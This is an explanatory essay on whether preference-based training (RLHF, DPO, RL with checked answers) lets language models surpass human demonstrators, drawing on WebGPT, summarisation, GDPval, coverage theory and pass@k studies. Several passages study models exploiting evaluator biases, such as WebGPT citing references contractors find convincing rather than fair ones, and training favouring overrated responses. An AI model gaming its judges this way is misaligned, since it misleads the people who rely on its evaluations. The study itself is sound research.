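The usual labels for these datasets don't show whether people wrote the responses or only judged them. The *UltraFeedback* paper tests its reward model on four "human annotated" datasets: WebGPT, the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's data and Stanford Human Preferences. People made the judgments in all four, but they wrote all the responses only in Stanford Human Preferences. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise lists Stanford Human Preferences and OpenAssistant under "Human-Labeled Datasets" together with Anthropic's data. The Stanford dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, does distinguish its human-written responses from Anthropic's machine-written ones.

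### Comparing answers beyond one's own writing

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, argues that RLHF can go beyond what annotators can write. Many on the team at first preferred supervised training on written examples, because each example carries more information than a comparison.

The report gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that a model that imitates annotators learns their worst answers along with the rest. Annotators are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write them, so a reward model trained on their comparisons soon learns to give poor answers low scores.

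The second reason is that the model may write better responses than any annotator could, in ways that "even the best annotators may not chart", and annotators can still say which of two such responses they prefer. The report compares this to art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists.

The evidence in the report mostly concerns consistency. A chart of successive versions of the model shows the worst answers gradually disappearing. A model could improve this way without beating its best annotator. The report offers RLHF as the reason for language models' superior writing, but as a hypothesis ("We posit") that the chart doesn't test. A direct test would compare a trained model's answers with those of human demonstrators, as Nakano and colleagues did.

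*Llama 2* also says that a model fine-tuned on demonstrations is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". But even for imitation, the human ceiling holds only under certain conditions.

### How imitators can beat their demonstrators

Imitation can remove random mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator faces the same choice many times and picks the best action 80% of the time, so that C* is 1.25. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when C* is below 2, a learner can ignore the rewards and copy the most common action. With 50 records, the chance that this learner copies the wrong action is less than one in 70,000, so it almost never makes the mistake that the demonstrator makes 20% of the time.

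*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) studies when a model can outperform every expert it learned from. In the basic setting, the experts answer the same questions and contribute equally, and the model learns the average of their answer distributions. Sampling from that average gives the model an expected reward equal to the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. Under these conditions, the cap in the Llama 2 report is correct.

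The result changes if the temperature, a sampling setting, is lowered so that the model favours its most probable answers. At temperature 1 the model samples from the distribution it has learned, and near 0 it nearly always gives the most probable answer, which works like a majority vote among the experts.

For example, suppose three experts each know a different one of three subjects and guess at random among four answers on the other two. If the questions are split evenly among the subjects, each expert is right half the time. Averaging the experts' answers to any question gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer 1/6. A model that learns this distribution is also right half the time at temperature 1, but near temperature 0 it is almost always right.

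Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models to predict moves in human Lichess games, using only games by players rated below a chosen limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A model trained with a limit of 1500 didn't surpass its players. The researchers attribute this to less diverse data, since a majority vote helps only if players make different mistakes. They also found that most of the gain came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

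In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect using facts about fictional people and places. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on text generated by simulated experts with different mistaken beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the true answer while the other 80 spread their errors over many false ones, so the true answer was the most common one. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

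This works because the simulated errors are independent. If most people share a misconception, the most common answer is that misconception, and lowering the temperature makes the model give it more often.

Specialisation can help even without a lower temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples from what it has learned is right 84% of the time. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both in this way requires

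E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g_a(x) − g_b(x)) ] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on question x, g is the probability that text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over test questions. The condition requires that people who know more about a question also tend to write more about it, so it fails on subjects where the least informed people write the most.

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) distinguishes several standards for calling a model superhuman. Two of his five ways for imitators to surpass people, reducing noise and combining specialists' expertise, can make a model better than the average person, or better overall than the best individual. To beat the best available person on every question, a model must do something more, such as combining facts known to different people.

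His formal model has an example of this. Three numbers, a, b and c, are unknown. One person has learned that a + b + c = 8 and a − b + c = 4, so they can work out that b is 2. Another has learned that a + b + c = 8 and a + b − c = 6, so they can work out that c is 1. Neither can work out a − b − c alone. A model trained on both records can find that a is 5 and therefore that a − b − c is 2.

Nakano and colleagues thought imitation alone was unlikely to lead far beyond human performance, but they allowed for the simplest of these effects, that a model might beat its demonstrators by being less noisy.

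Cunningham's last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use to make judgments but can't fully put into words or reproduce in their own work. He counts RLHF as a way to use this knowledge because the model learns from how people rate responses instead of how they write them.

In the worked example, the sampling policy writes A 70% of the time and B 5%. Lowering its temperature would make it write A every time and reduce its average intended reward from 0.15 to 0. Comparisons, however, can show that B is better even though it is rare.

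## Models that surpassed human demonstrators

In the worked example, annotators who couldn't write response B could still teach a model to give it by recognising that it was better. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI published three experiments that bear on whether this happens in practice. They trained a simulated robot to do backflips that nobody had demonstrated, a model to summarise Reddit posts, and a model to answer questions by searching the web.

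### Teaching a robot to backflip

People can't easily demonstrate movements for a robot to imitate if it has many joints and a body unlike a person's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) looked for a method for tasks like this, in which people "can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it".

They tried their method on simulated robots and Atari video games. The policy begins by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or says they can't tell. A reward model learns to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, where a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person chooses at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when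 one clip is obviously better. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores while people keep comparing clips of its latest behaviour.

The policy produced every clip that people compared. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy. Human behaviour therefore contributed nothing to coverage, and the policy's skill came from people's judgments and its own trial and error.

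The first tests used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the policies. On most of the eight robotics tasks, the evaluators were contractors who had read a short description of the goal. A typical comparison took them three to five seconds. After 700 comparisons, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

On a few tasks, training on human judgments worked better than training on the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. People favoured clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the score.

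Christiano and colleagues then taught behaviours that had no existing reward. With 900 comparisons, a one-legged robot called Hopper learned in less than an hour to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. With about 1,300 comparisons, a policy in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars much of the time.

The backflips show that people can teach a behaviour without demonstrating it, but they don't show how far the policy surpassed people, because nobody tried to steer the robot through a backflip by hand. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers made these comparisons themselves and knew exactly what they wanted, and a backflip is easy to recognise in a short clip.

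In the game Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, while a policy trained on labels computed from the game's score eventually performed nearly as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and difficult to evaluate.

The robotics tasks had a similar problem, which the researchers removed in advance. The standard rewards for these tasks include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. The researchers dropped the penalty because the contractors giving feedback couldn't see torque in the videos.

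### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post. Stiennon and colleagues kept about 123,000 posts whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, and compared their models' summaries with the posters' own. Labellers chose the one that more faithfully conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a model trained with RLHF, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to the posters' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate posters, the figure was 43%. The researchers sampled from both models at temperature 0, which reduces random mistakes, so the larger model fell short of the posters even with that advantage.

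Labellers preferred the summaries from models trained on comparisons partly for their length, since longer summaries can include more of the post. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts labellers' choices from the identity of the two writers and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. The correction lowered the models' preference rates by about five percentage points, to about 65% for a larger version with 6.7 billion parameters. On a scale from 1 to 7, labellers gave this larger model's summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries.

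These numbers overstate how much the models surpassed people, because the posters weren't trying to meet the labellers' standard. They wrote for other Reddit users, who could read the full post.

A test on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail shows how much a writer's purpose can matter. The human standard was the highlights that the news sites published with each article. Labellers gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, and they gave the article's first three sentences 6.23. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the first three sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, probably because news sites write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article.

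By this standard, copying three sentences surpasses human writers. Simple copying did badly on the Reddit posts, which is one reason Stiennon and colleagues chose them for the main experiment.

Besides the labellers' judgments, the training comparisons included some of the posters' own summaries, so the reward model learned directly how labellers ranked human summaries against a model's. A policy that only matched the posters would have won half the time, so their summaries don't explain the 61% win rate.

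The experiment also didn't include a model trained to imitate good summaries written by labellers. Such a model might have beaten the Reddit posters too, but labellers had spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and the researchers couldn't afford to have them spend as long writing summaries.

### Answering questions with a web browser

Nakano and colleagues made a fairer comparison by paying people to do the same task as their model, WebGPT. Both searched the web to answer questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The model used text commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then wrote an answer that cited its quotations. The demonstrators used a graphical interface that gave them nearly the same information and actions.

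Fifty-six contractors, most of them graduates, supplied the comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about ten, so judging answers was not much quicker than writing them.

The best model was trained to imitate the demonstrations. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the comparisons picked one. This version used no reinforcement learning, so the comparisons affected only which of its answers was chosen.

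| First answer | Second answer | How often people preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | A demonstrator's | 56% |
| Best of 64 | The highest-voted on Reddit | 69% |
| Best of 64 | A single answer from the imitator | 68% |
| A single answer after reinforcement learning | A single answer from the imitator | 58% |

The 56% result against the demonstrators is the most informative result from the three experiments comparing people and models. Demonstrators and judges worked from very similar criteria, and the model's answers resembled the demonstrators' in style and also included references, so judges couldn't easily tell them apart. The 69% result against Reddit is less informative. Nakano and colleagues note that many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers. Reddit answers also look different from the model's, even with the model's citations removed for this test.

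Nakano and colleagues take the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, but they acknowledge that a less noisy imitator might also have passed 50%.

The other results suggest that the researchers' own imitator was worse than its demonstrators. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across all these comparisons, the best-of-64 answers' win rates of 56% against demonstrators and 68% against the imitator imply that the imitator would beat demonstrators only about 37% of the time. The researchers had already tuned the imitator's temperature using human ratings, so an obviously noisy setting doesn't explain the gap. On this estimate, choosing among the 64 answers took the model from well below its demonstrators to slightly above them.

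### What it means to surpass a demonstrator

A win rate compares one party's usual work with another's. The WebGPT comparison used an answer from whichever contractor had handled each question, so the model could win 56% of the time overall and still lose to the best contractor. Contractors who spent 15 minutes on an answer might also have written a better one in an hour. The reward model may have helped mainly by rejecting poor answers. In that case, the model was more consistent than the demonstrators but wrote nothing they couldn't have written at their best.

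Random disagreement among judges makes a model's lead look smaller than it is. WebGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time. If all pairs of answers were equally hard to judge, each labeller would have picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. A model with the more popular answer on 59% of questions would then win about 56% of the individual votes.

Biases that judges share don't average out in this way, and they can favour the model. In both language projects, the people whose choices trained the reward model came from the same group as those who judged the result. A model trained on thousands of their choices can learn their tastes, including a preference for longer text, which the Reddit posters had no chance to do.

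Judges who know no more than the demonstrators are also likely to miss the same mistakes. Nakano and colleagues didn't require contractors to check facts independently, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. Instead, contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. The researchers warn that this encourages a model to pick references that contractors will find convincing, even if they don't reflect the evidence fairly.

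WebGPT's lead over the demonstrators doesn't seem to have come from greater factual accuracy, on which labellers rated the two about equal. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, WebGPT did worse than people, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative.

The model therefore surpassed its demonstrators by the judges' standard. Whether it also surpassed them under the intended reward depends on how well the judges could recognise a better answer.

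### Blind comparisons with professionals

WebGPT's contractors answered questions on many subjects, usually without expertise in them. More recent studies compare models with experienced professionals and ask other professionals to judge the work without knowing who produced it. The results show how much models have improved on tasks that people judge, but not how much of that improvement came from RLHF, because the models learned from many signals besides human comparisons.

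*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own jobs, and a typical task took an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work from models and human experts, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. They judged the best model's work, from Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so they were no more consistent than WebGPT's contractors.

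Models have since moved well past that point. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates count a tie as a full success, whereas Nakano and colleagues counted it as half. GDPval scores reflect human judgment only when experts grade the work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader as a cheaper substitute, and it agreed with experts 66% of the time.

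GDPval covers only part of what professionals do. Each task comes with complete instructions and allows a single attempt, and the set leaves out work that depends on talking to other people or on extensive tacit knowledge. A model performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it less context.

The blinding was imperfect too. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so graders could sometimes guess that a model had done the work. Such guesses can affect ratings. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, describes an experiment in which 1,682 participants found the AI's stories better written and more engaging, especially when told that a person had written them. If professional graders also favor work they believe a person did, imperfect blinding would have lowered the models' scores on GDPval.

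A study at Stanford Law School resembles WebGPT's design more closely, because the same people wrote the human answers and judged the results. Sixteen professors answered 40 questions about contract law, then graded answers without knowing whether each came from a colleague or a language model. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that the AI won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% win rate corresponds to a reward lead of about 1.1, compared with WebGPT's lead of about 0.24 over its demonstrators. Law professors can catch legal errors that most contractors would miss, so their approval is better evidence that an answer is correct.

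Former journal editors reached a similar verdict on peer review, in which experts comment on research papers. In a Harvard experiment, the editors compared reviews of unpublished papers without knowing who had written each review. They preferred the AI's reviews to those of well-paid experts in most cases, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. The human reviews weren't easy to beat, since the papers' authors rated most of them highly.

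The experiment also used the model GPT-5.5 as a judge. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* takes its headline figure from GPT-5.5's verdicts on reviews written by Claude. The editors' choices are better evidence of what skilled people prefer. Neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 could tell from the reviews alone whether following the advice would help a paper get published, and the experiment didn't test this.

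## The limit set by the model that is sampled

People can only compare responses that someone or something has written, so even a perfect judge can't teach a model to prefer an answer that never comes up. In the worked example, the best response, B, had a probability of 5%, and about 70 of the 1,000 pairs compared it with A. If B's probability were one in a million, 1,000 pairs would contain it 0.002 times on average, and collecting 70 comparisons with A would take roughly 50 million pairs.

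Rarity also matters in the later stage, when the model writes new responses for the reward model to score. The reward model might give B a high score after training on similar responses, but that score can't affect training until the model writes B or something close to it.

### How far training moves a model from its data

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ask whether good coverage is realistic for language models. They drop the Bradley-Terry formula and allow circular preferences, but their guarantee for fixed datasets still depends on a coverage coefficient. They cite two measurements that suggest this coefficient is very large in practice.

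In Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, the average ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the starting model's exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion, during RLHF. Ye and colleagues used a larger version of Google's Gemma model to collect data for training a smaller one, and the average KL divergence between the two was 456.4. They conclude that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to yield the optimal policy.

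The ratios are so large because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training makes each token of a 250-token response about 10.5% more probable, the whole response becomes exp(25) times more probable.

This evidence is indirect, because the ratios concern exact wordings. A model that learns to express the same content in a new style can have an enormous ratio even if the quality of that content is clear from the data. The coefficient in Ye and colleagues' own theorem compares errors in predicting preferences rather than using probability ratios, and it can be much smaller.

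Fixed datasets also work better in practice than one might expect from a ratio of 72 billion. Ye and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a fixed set of comparisons, using a relative of DPO. A preference model rated its answers above the starting model's 88% of the time. A version trained on new comparisons collected over three rounds beat the fixed-data version 78% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate test with GPT-4 as the judge, the starting model won 4.6% of comparisons against GPT-4's answers, the fixed-data model 9.4% and the three-round model 17.7%. Fresh data may not explain the whole difference, because the three-round version also used the best of four samples as one response in each pair.

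### How fresh samples move the limit

In the worked example, suppose the first round of training finds the best policy under a drift penalty with β = 1, and the labels follow the intended reward. B's probability then rises from 5% to about 24%, and the coverage coefficient for "always B" falls from 20 to about 4. The next 1,000 pairs contain B nearly 500 times, up from about 100.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this effect for DPO. Their target, π\*, is the best policy under the drift penalty. They describe each response by a list of features, and each policy by a list of weights on those features. Their measure of coverage compares how much the features vary under two policies. If V(π) is the covariance matrix of the features of π's responses, the coverage of the target by π is the smallest C for which

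V(π\*) ≤ C · V(π)

The inequality means that in every direction of the feature space, the target's responses vary at most C times as much as those of the sampling policy π. C is large if the target's responses vary much more in accuracy than π's. C never exceeds the largest probability ratio and may be far below it.

Coverage changes as the model trains, so Kim and colleagues define C(r) as the worst coverage among all policies whose weights lie within a distance r of the target's. R is the largest distance they allow at the start, and C is short for C(R).

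There is a proven lower bound on the error of a learner limited to n pairs from the starting model. For any method, there is some target for which the expected KL error is at least of order C/n, up to a fixed cap. Bringing the weights within a distance ε of the target takes on the order of C/ε² pairs.

On-policy DPO samples a new batch from the latest model in each round. The number of pairs it needs is about the larger of

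C · ln(R/ε) and R²/ε²

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The cost of poor coverage therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, while the term with 1/ε² doesn't involve coverage. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 100 million pairs for the fixed dataset and 250,000 for on-policy training.

The saving comes from a feedback loop. The error after a round depends on how well the policy that supplied the batch covers the target:

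(next error)² ≈ a · C(current error) / n

Here n is the batch size and a combines the other constants. A smaller error puts the next sampling policy closer to the target, where coverage is better, so the next batch reduces the error further. The table shows four rounds with a/n = 0.01 and C(r) = e^(2r), a crude upper bound that always holds.

| Round | Error bound before | Coverage bound | Error bound after |
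|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 403 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

If all four batches came from the starting model, the same formula would give a final error bound of 1.0 instead of 0.12.

The analysis assumes an exact preference oracle. Individual labels can still vary by chance, but their probabilities must follow the true reward. Otherwise, the model will converge to the oracle's preferences instead.

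Fresh sampling doesn't remove the need for a large first batch. Kim and colleagues note that both methods need about C samples before they can learn much, because the first batch always comes from the starting model. If C is a million, the first batch must contain about a million pairs.

Training needs fewer samples to get started if the model can find B in stages. Suppose that B requires six independent good choices, and that the model makes each one 10% of the time. It then writes B once in a million responses, but nearly half of its responses contain at least one good choice. If evaluators prefer responses with more of them, training can raise the probability of each choice separately. At 50% each, B appears once in 64 responses, and at 90% each, it appears more than half the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly explains how models come to solve long reasoning problems.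 The chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length, so improving the steps a model can already take makes longer solutions reachable.

The responses in the dataset can also come from a different language model. Kim and colleagues remark that this model's coverage then replaces the starting model's in their lower bound. Suppose half of the compared responses come from a model that writes B 5% of the time. B then makes up about 2.5% of the data, and the coefficient for "always B" falls from a million to about 40, even though the model in training still almost never writes B.

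In one variant of their Atari tests, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only from the start of training. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated the same sequence of moves endlessly. The labels came from the game's true score, so errors of judgment can't explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the policy's behaviour changing during training, which meant that the reward model captured only part of the true reward. An untrained policy loses many points at Pong and wins few, so the early clips probably contained much more evidence about losing points than about scoring them.

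### Human text and the sampling policy

People still influence coverage when a model writes all the responses, because the model learned which responses are likely from text written mostly by people. If hardly anyone writes answers like B, the model may hardly ever write them either.

But this influence doesn't cap responses at human ability. The model may be fairly likely to produce a response that no individual could write if the response combines things that different people often write, as in the experiments on imitators that beat their demonstrators. It may also be very unlikely to produce a response that any expert could write, if the training text contains few examples like it.

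*Select and Improve* (2026) shows how fine-tuning data can affect later reinforcement learning. The researchers created two types of problem, one suited to reasoning forwards and the other to reasoning backwards. They fine-tuned models on solutions that used only one strategy, or on a random mixture of both. During reinforcement learning, the models trained on one strategy mastered the matching type of problem and made essentially no progress on the other. The model trained on the mixture chose a strategy at random at first, but soon learned which one each problem needed. Reinforcement learning improved its choice between strategies it had already learned from the fine-tuning data.

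Reinforcement learning can improve a skill even when the model rarely succeeds at first. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages in the training of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One checkpoint from late in pretraining solved only 2.5% of a set of arithmetic problems before reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 79.5 percentage points on average, while rewarding answers at random raised it by only 4.3. Pretraining had therefore prepared the model to learn the skill through reinforcement learning.

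### Many attempts at problems with checkable answers

Training on automatically checked answers helps separate the limit of sampling from the limits of human judgment. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and rewards the model if it passes. The program can reject a correct answer because of its format or accept a lucky guess, but it doesn't use human preferences. If such training can't take a model beyond what it already samples, the limit comes mainly from the starting model and the training method.

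Researchers often test this by giving a model k attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A solution that the model finds in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of turning up at least once in 256 attempts. One that it finds once in a million attempts has only a 0.1% chance of turning up in 1,024.

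Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the trained model solved almost no problems that the starting model couldn't.

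Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school-level problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The starting model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability of the models trained with reinforcement learning was "bounded by" that of the starting models. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did better than the starting model at every number of attempts. This fits Kim and colleagues' remark about coverage, because the stronger model supplies solutions that the weaker one rarely or never samples. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

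However, a fall in pass@k can hide progress. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and cause it to lose solutions to other problems. In the paper's experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised the success rate on a single attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

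Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved some of them, but it failed on a larger number of problems that the starting model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting model's. These updates had no correct answer to reinforce, so they could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers.

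Others replied that Yue and colleagues had studied training that was too short. The best-known example, *ProRL* (2025), reported solving problems that its starting model had failed despite extensive sampling. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested 20 publicly released models with up to 32 billion parameters, including a later version of ProRL trained for 3,000 steps. Yang gave each trained model and its starting model eight attempts per problem. To measure new problem-solving ability, Yang took the trained model's score on problems where the starting model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, then subtracted the starting model's score on problems where the trained model had done the same.

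This difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from the trained model finishing within the length limit, or being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions to check 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. Longer training didn't predict more new solutions.

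The result for *ProRL* is less clear, because it accounted for two of the five cases that held up. Yang's measure leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but on which some attempts reached the length limit. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise *ProRL*'s gain from new problems to 6.7 points. The starting models in Yang's study had also learned from stronger models' solutions or came with a built-in reasoning mode, so they may have had less to discover than a plain pretrained model.

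The best evidence that reinforcement learning can build new methods comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several steps. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

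On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 tries, but after reinforcement learning it could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries. Early in training, it mainly got better at single steps. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps after about 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the change.

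The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one element at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems that were too long for this method, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it solved 57 of 160 such problems with 16 attempts at each. It also correctly used a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required in seven of nine test circuits.

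The pretraining data still mattered. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the overall share of string-shortening steps the same but scattered them instead of keeping them consecutive, the model didn't reliably develop the shortcuts. It needed examples of consecutive shortening steps, even though none of those examples contained a complete shortcut.

The dispute remains open in late 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without exploration from outside, this training mainly reweights what the model already samples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes an intermediate position. Its starting model could solve all 29 problems that short training had fixed when given 64 attempts, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

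The results of Yang and of Abdulsalam and colleagues are compatible because they come from different conditions. The string-rewriting model could practise shortcuts on easier problems before attempting the hardest ones, and the researchers designed the task so that combining familiar steps would help. Yang tested released models on ordinary physics and mathematics problems, where there may be no such path. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection where the model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of the model's competence. A response as rare as one in a million may therefore become reachable if the model already produces useful parts of it and is rewarded for producing them.

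## What the guarantee takes from the evaluator

The evaluator chooses the winner from the responses that sampling makes available for comparison. The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove for fixed datasets assumes the evaluator's standard is correct, so a policy can meet the guarantee and still do badly by the standard we care about.

### Separating the two rewards

The intended reward is r*, and the evaluator's reward, the score that the evaluator's judgments reflect, is r_h. A policy π has an average score of J*(π) under r* and J_h(π) under r_h. The theorem bounds J_h(π_c) − J_h(π̂), where π_c is the comparator policy and π̂ is the learned one, but the quantity of interest is J*(π_c) − J*(π̂).

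For any policy, J*(π) = J_h(π) + E_π[r* − r_h], where E_π means the average over the responses that π gives. Writing this out for both policies and subtracting gives

J*(π_c) − J*(π̂) = [J_h(π_c) − J_h(π̂)] + E_π_c[r* − r_h] + E_π̂[r_h − r*]

| Part | Meaning | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| J_h(π_c) − J_h(π̂) | Shortfall by the evaluator's standard | Better coverage and more comparisons |
| E_π_c[r* − r_h] | How much the evaluator underrates the comparator's responses | Better judgment of those responses |
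| E_π̂[r_h − r*] | How much the evaluator overrates the learned policy's responses | Better judgment of those responses |

The equation holds exactly, whatever errors the evaluator makes. Only relative errors matter, because adding the same number to r_h for every response to a prompt raises the overrating and lowers the underrating by the same amount.

Overrating is more dangerous than underrating. One can choose the comparator without looking at the evaluator's scores, but training favours responses that score well, including those the evaluator overrates.

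### Random error, indifference and systematic error

An evaluator can fail to pick the better response for several reasons, and more labels help with only one of them. In the worked example, response B has an intended reward of 2 and response H has an intended reward of 1, so B is better.

With random error, the evaluator's choices follow the intended reward, but chance affects each one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 means that the evaluator picks B 73% of the time. If p is the chance of picking the better response, the number of labels needed for a 95% chance that most of them favour it is about

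n ≈ 1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.73, this is about 10 labels. Zhu and colleagues mention that all rewards can be divided by a temperature, which sets the scale of the noise, but they fix it at 1. At a temperature of 10, the evaluator picks B only 52.5% of the time, and the same confidence takes about 1,080 labels.

More noise also makes training more cautious. In the worked example with 1,000 pairs, the pessimistic method chose B. If the evaluator is ten times noisier, the lower bounds for B and H both fall below zero, and the method chooses A, the ordinary response. It needs about 5,800 pairs to choose B again. A reward model fitted with the usual formula also learns gaps one tenth as large, so a drift penalty of β = 0.1 holds the policy back as much as β = 1 did before.

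An indifferent evaluator sees no difference between responses B and H, although they do differ. B wins half of its comparisons with H, and more labels only measure the tie more precisely. Training under a drift penalty then keeps the ratio between their probabilities at its starting value of one B for every three H.

An evaluator with systematic error reliably prefers the worse response. Suppose the evaluator scores the worse response, H, at 1 and the better response, B, at only 0.5, perhaps because B uses an unfamiliar method. B then wins about 38% of its comparisons with H, and collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to rank H above B.

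The table gives the chance that most labels favour B, the better response.

| Evaluator | 11 labels | 101 labels | 1,001 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error, noise scale 1 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Random error, noise scale 10 | 57% | 69% | 94% |
| Indifference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
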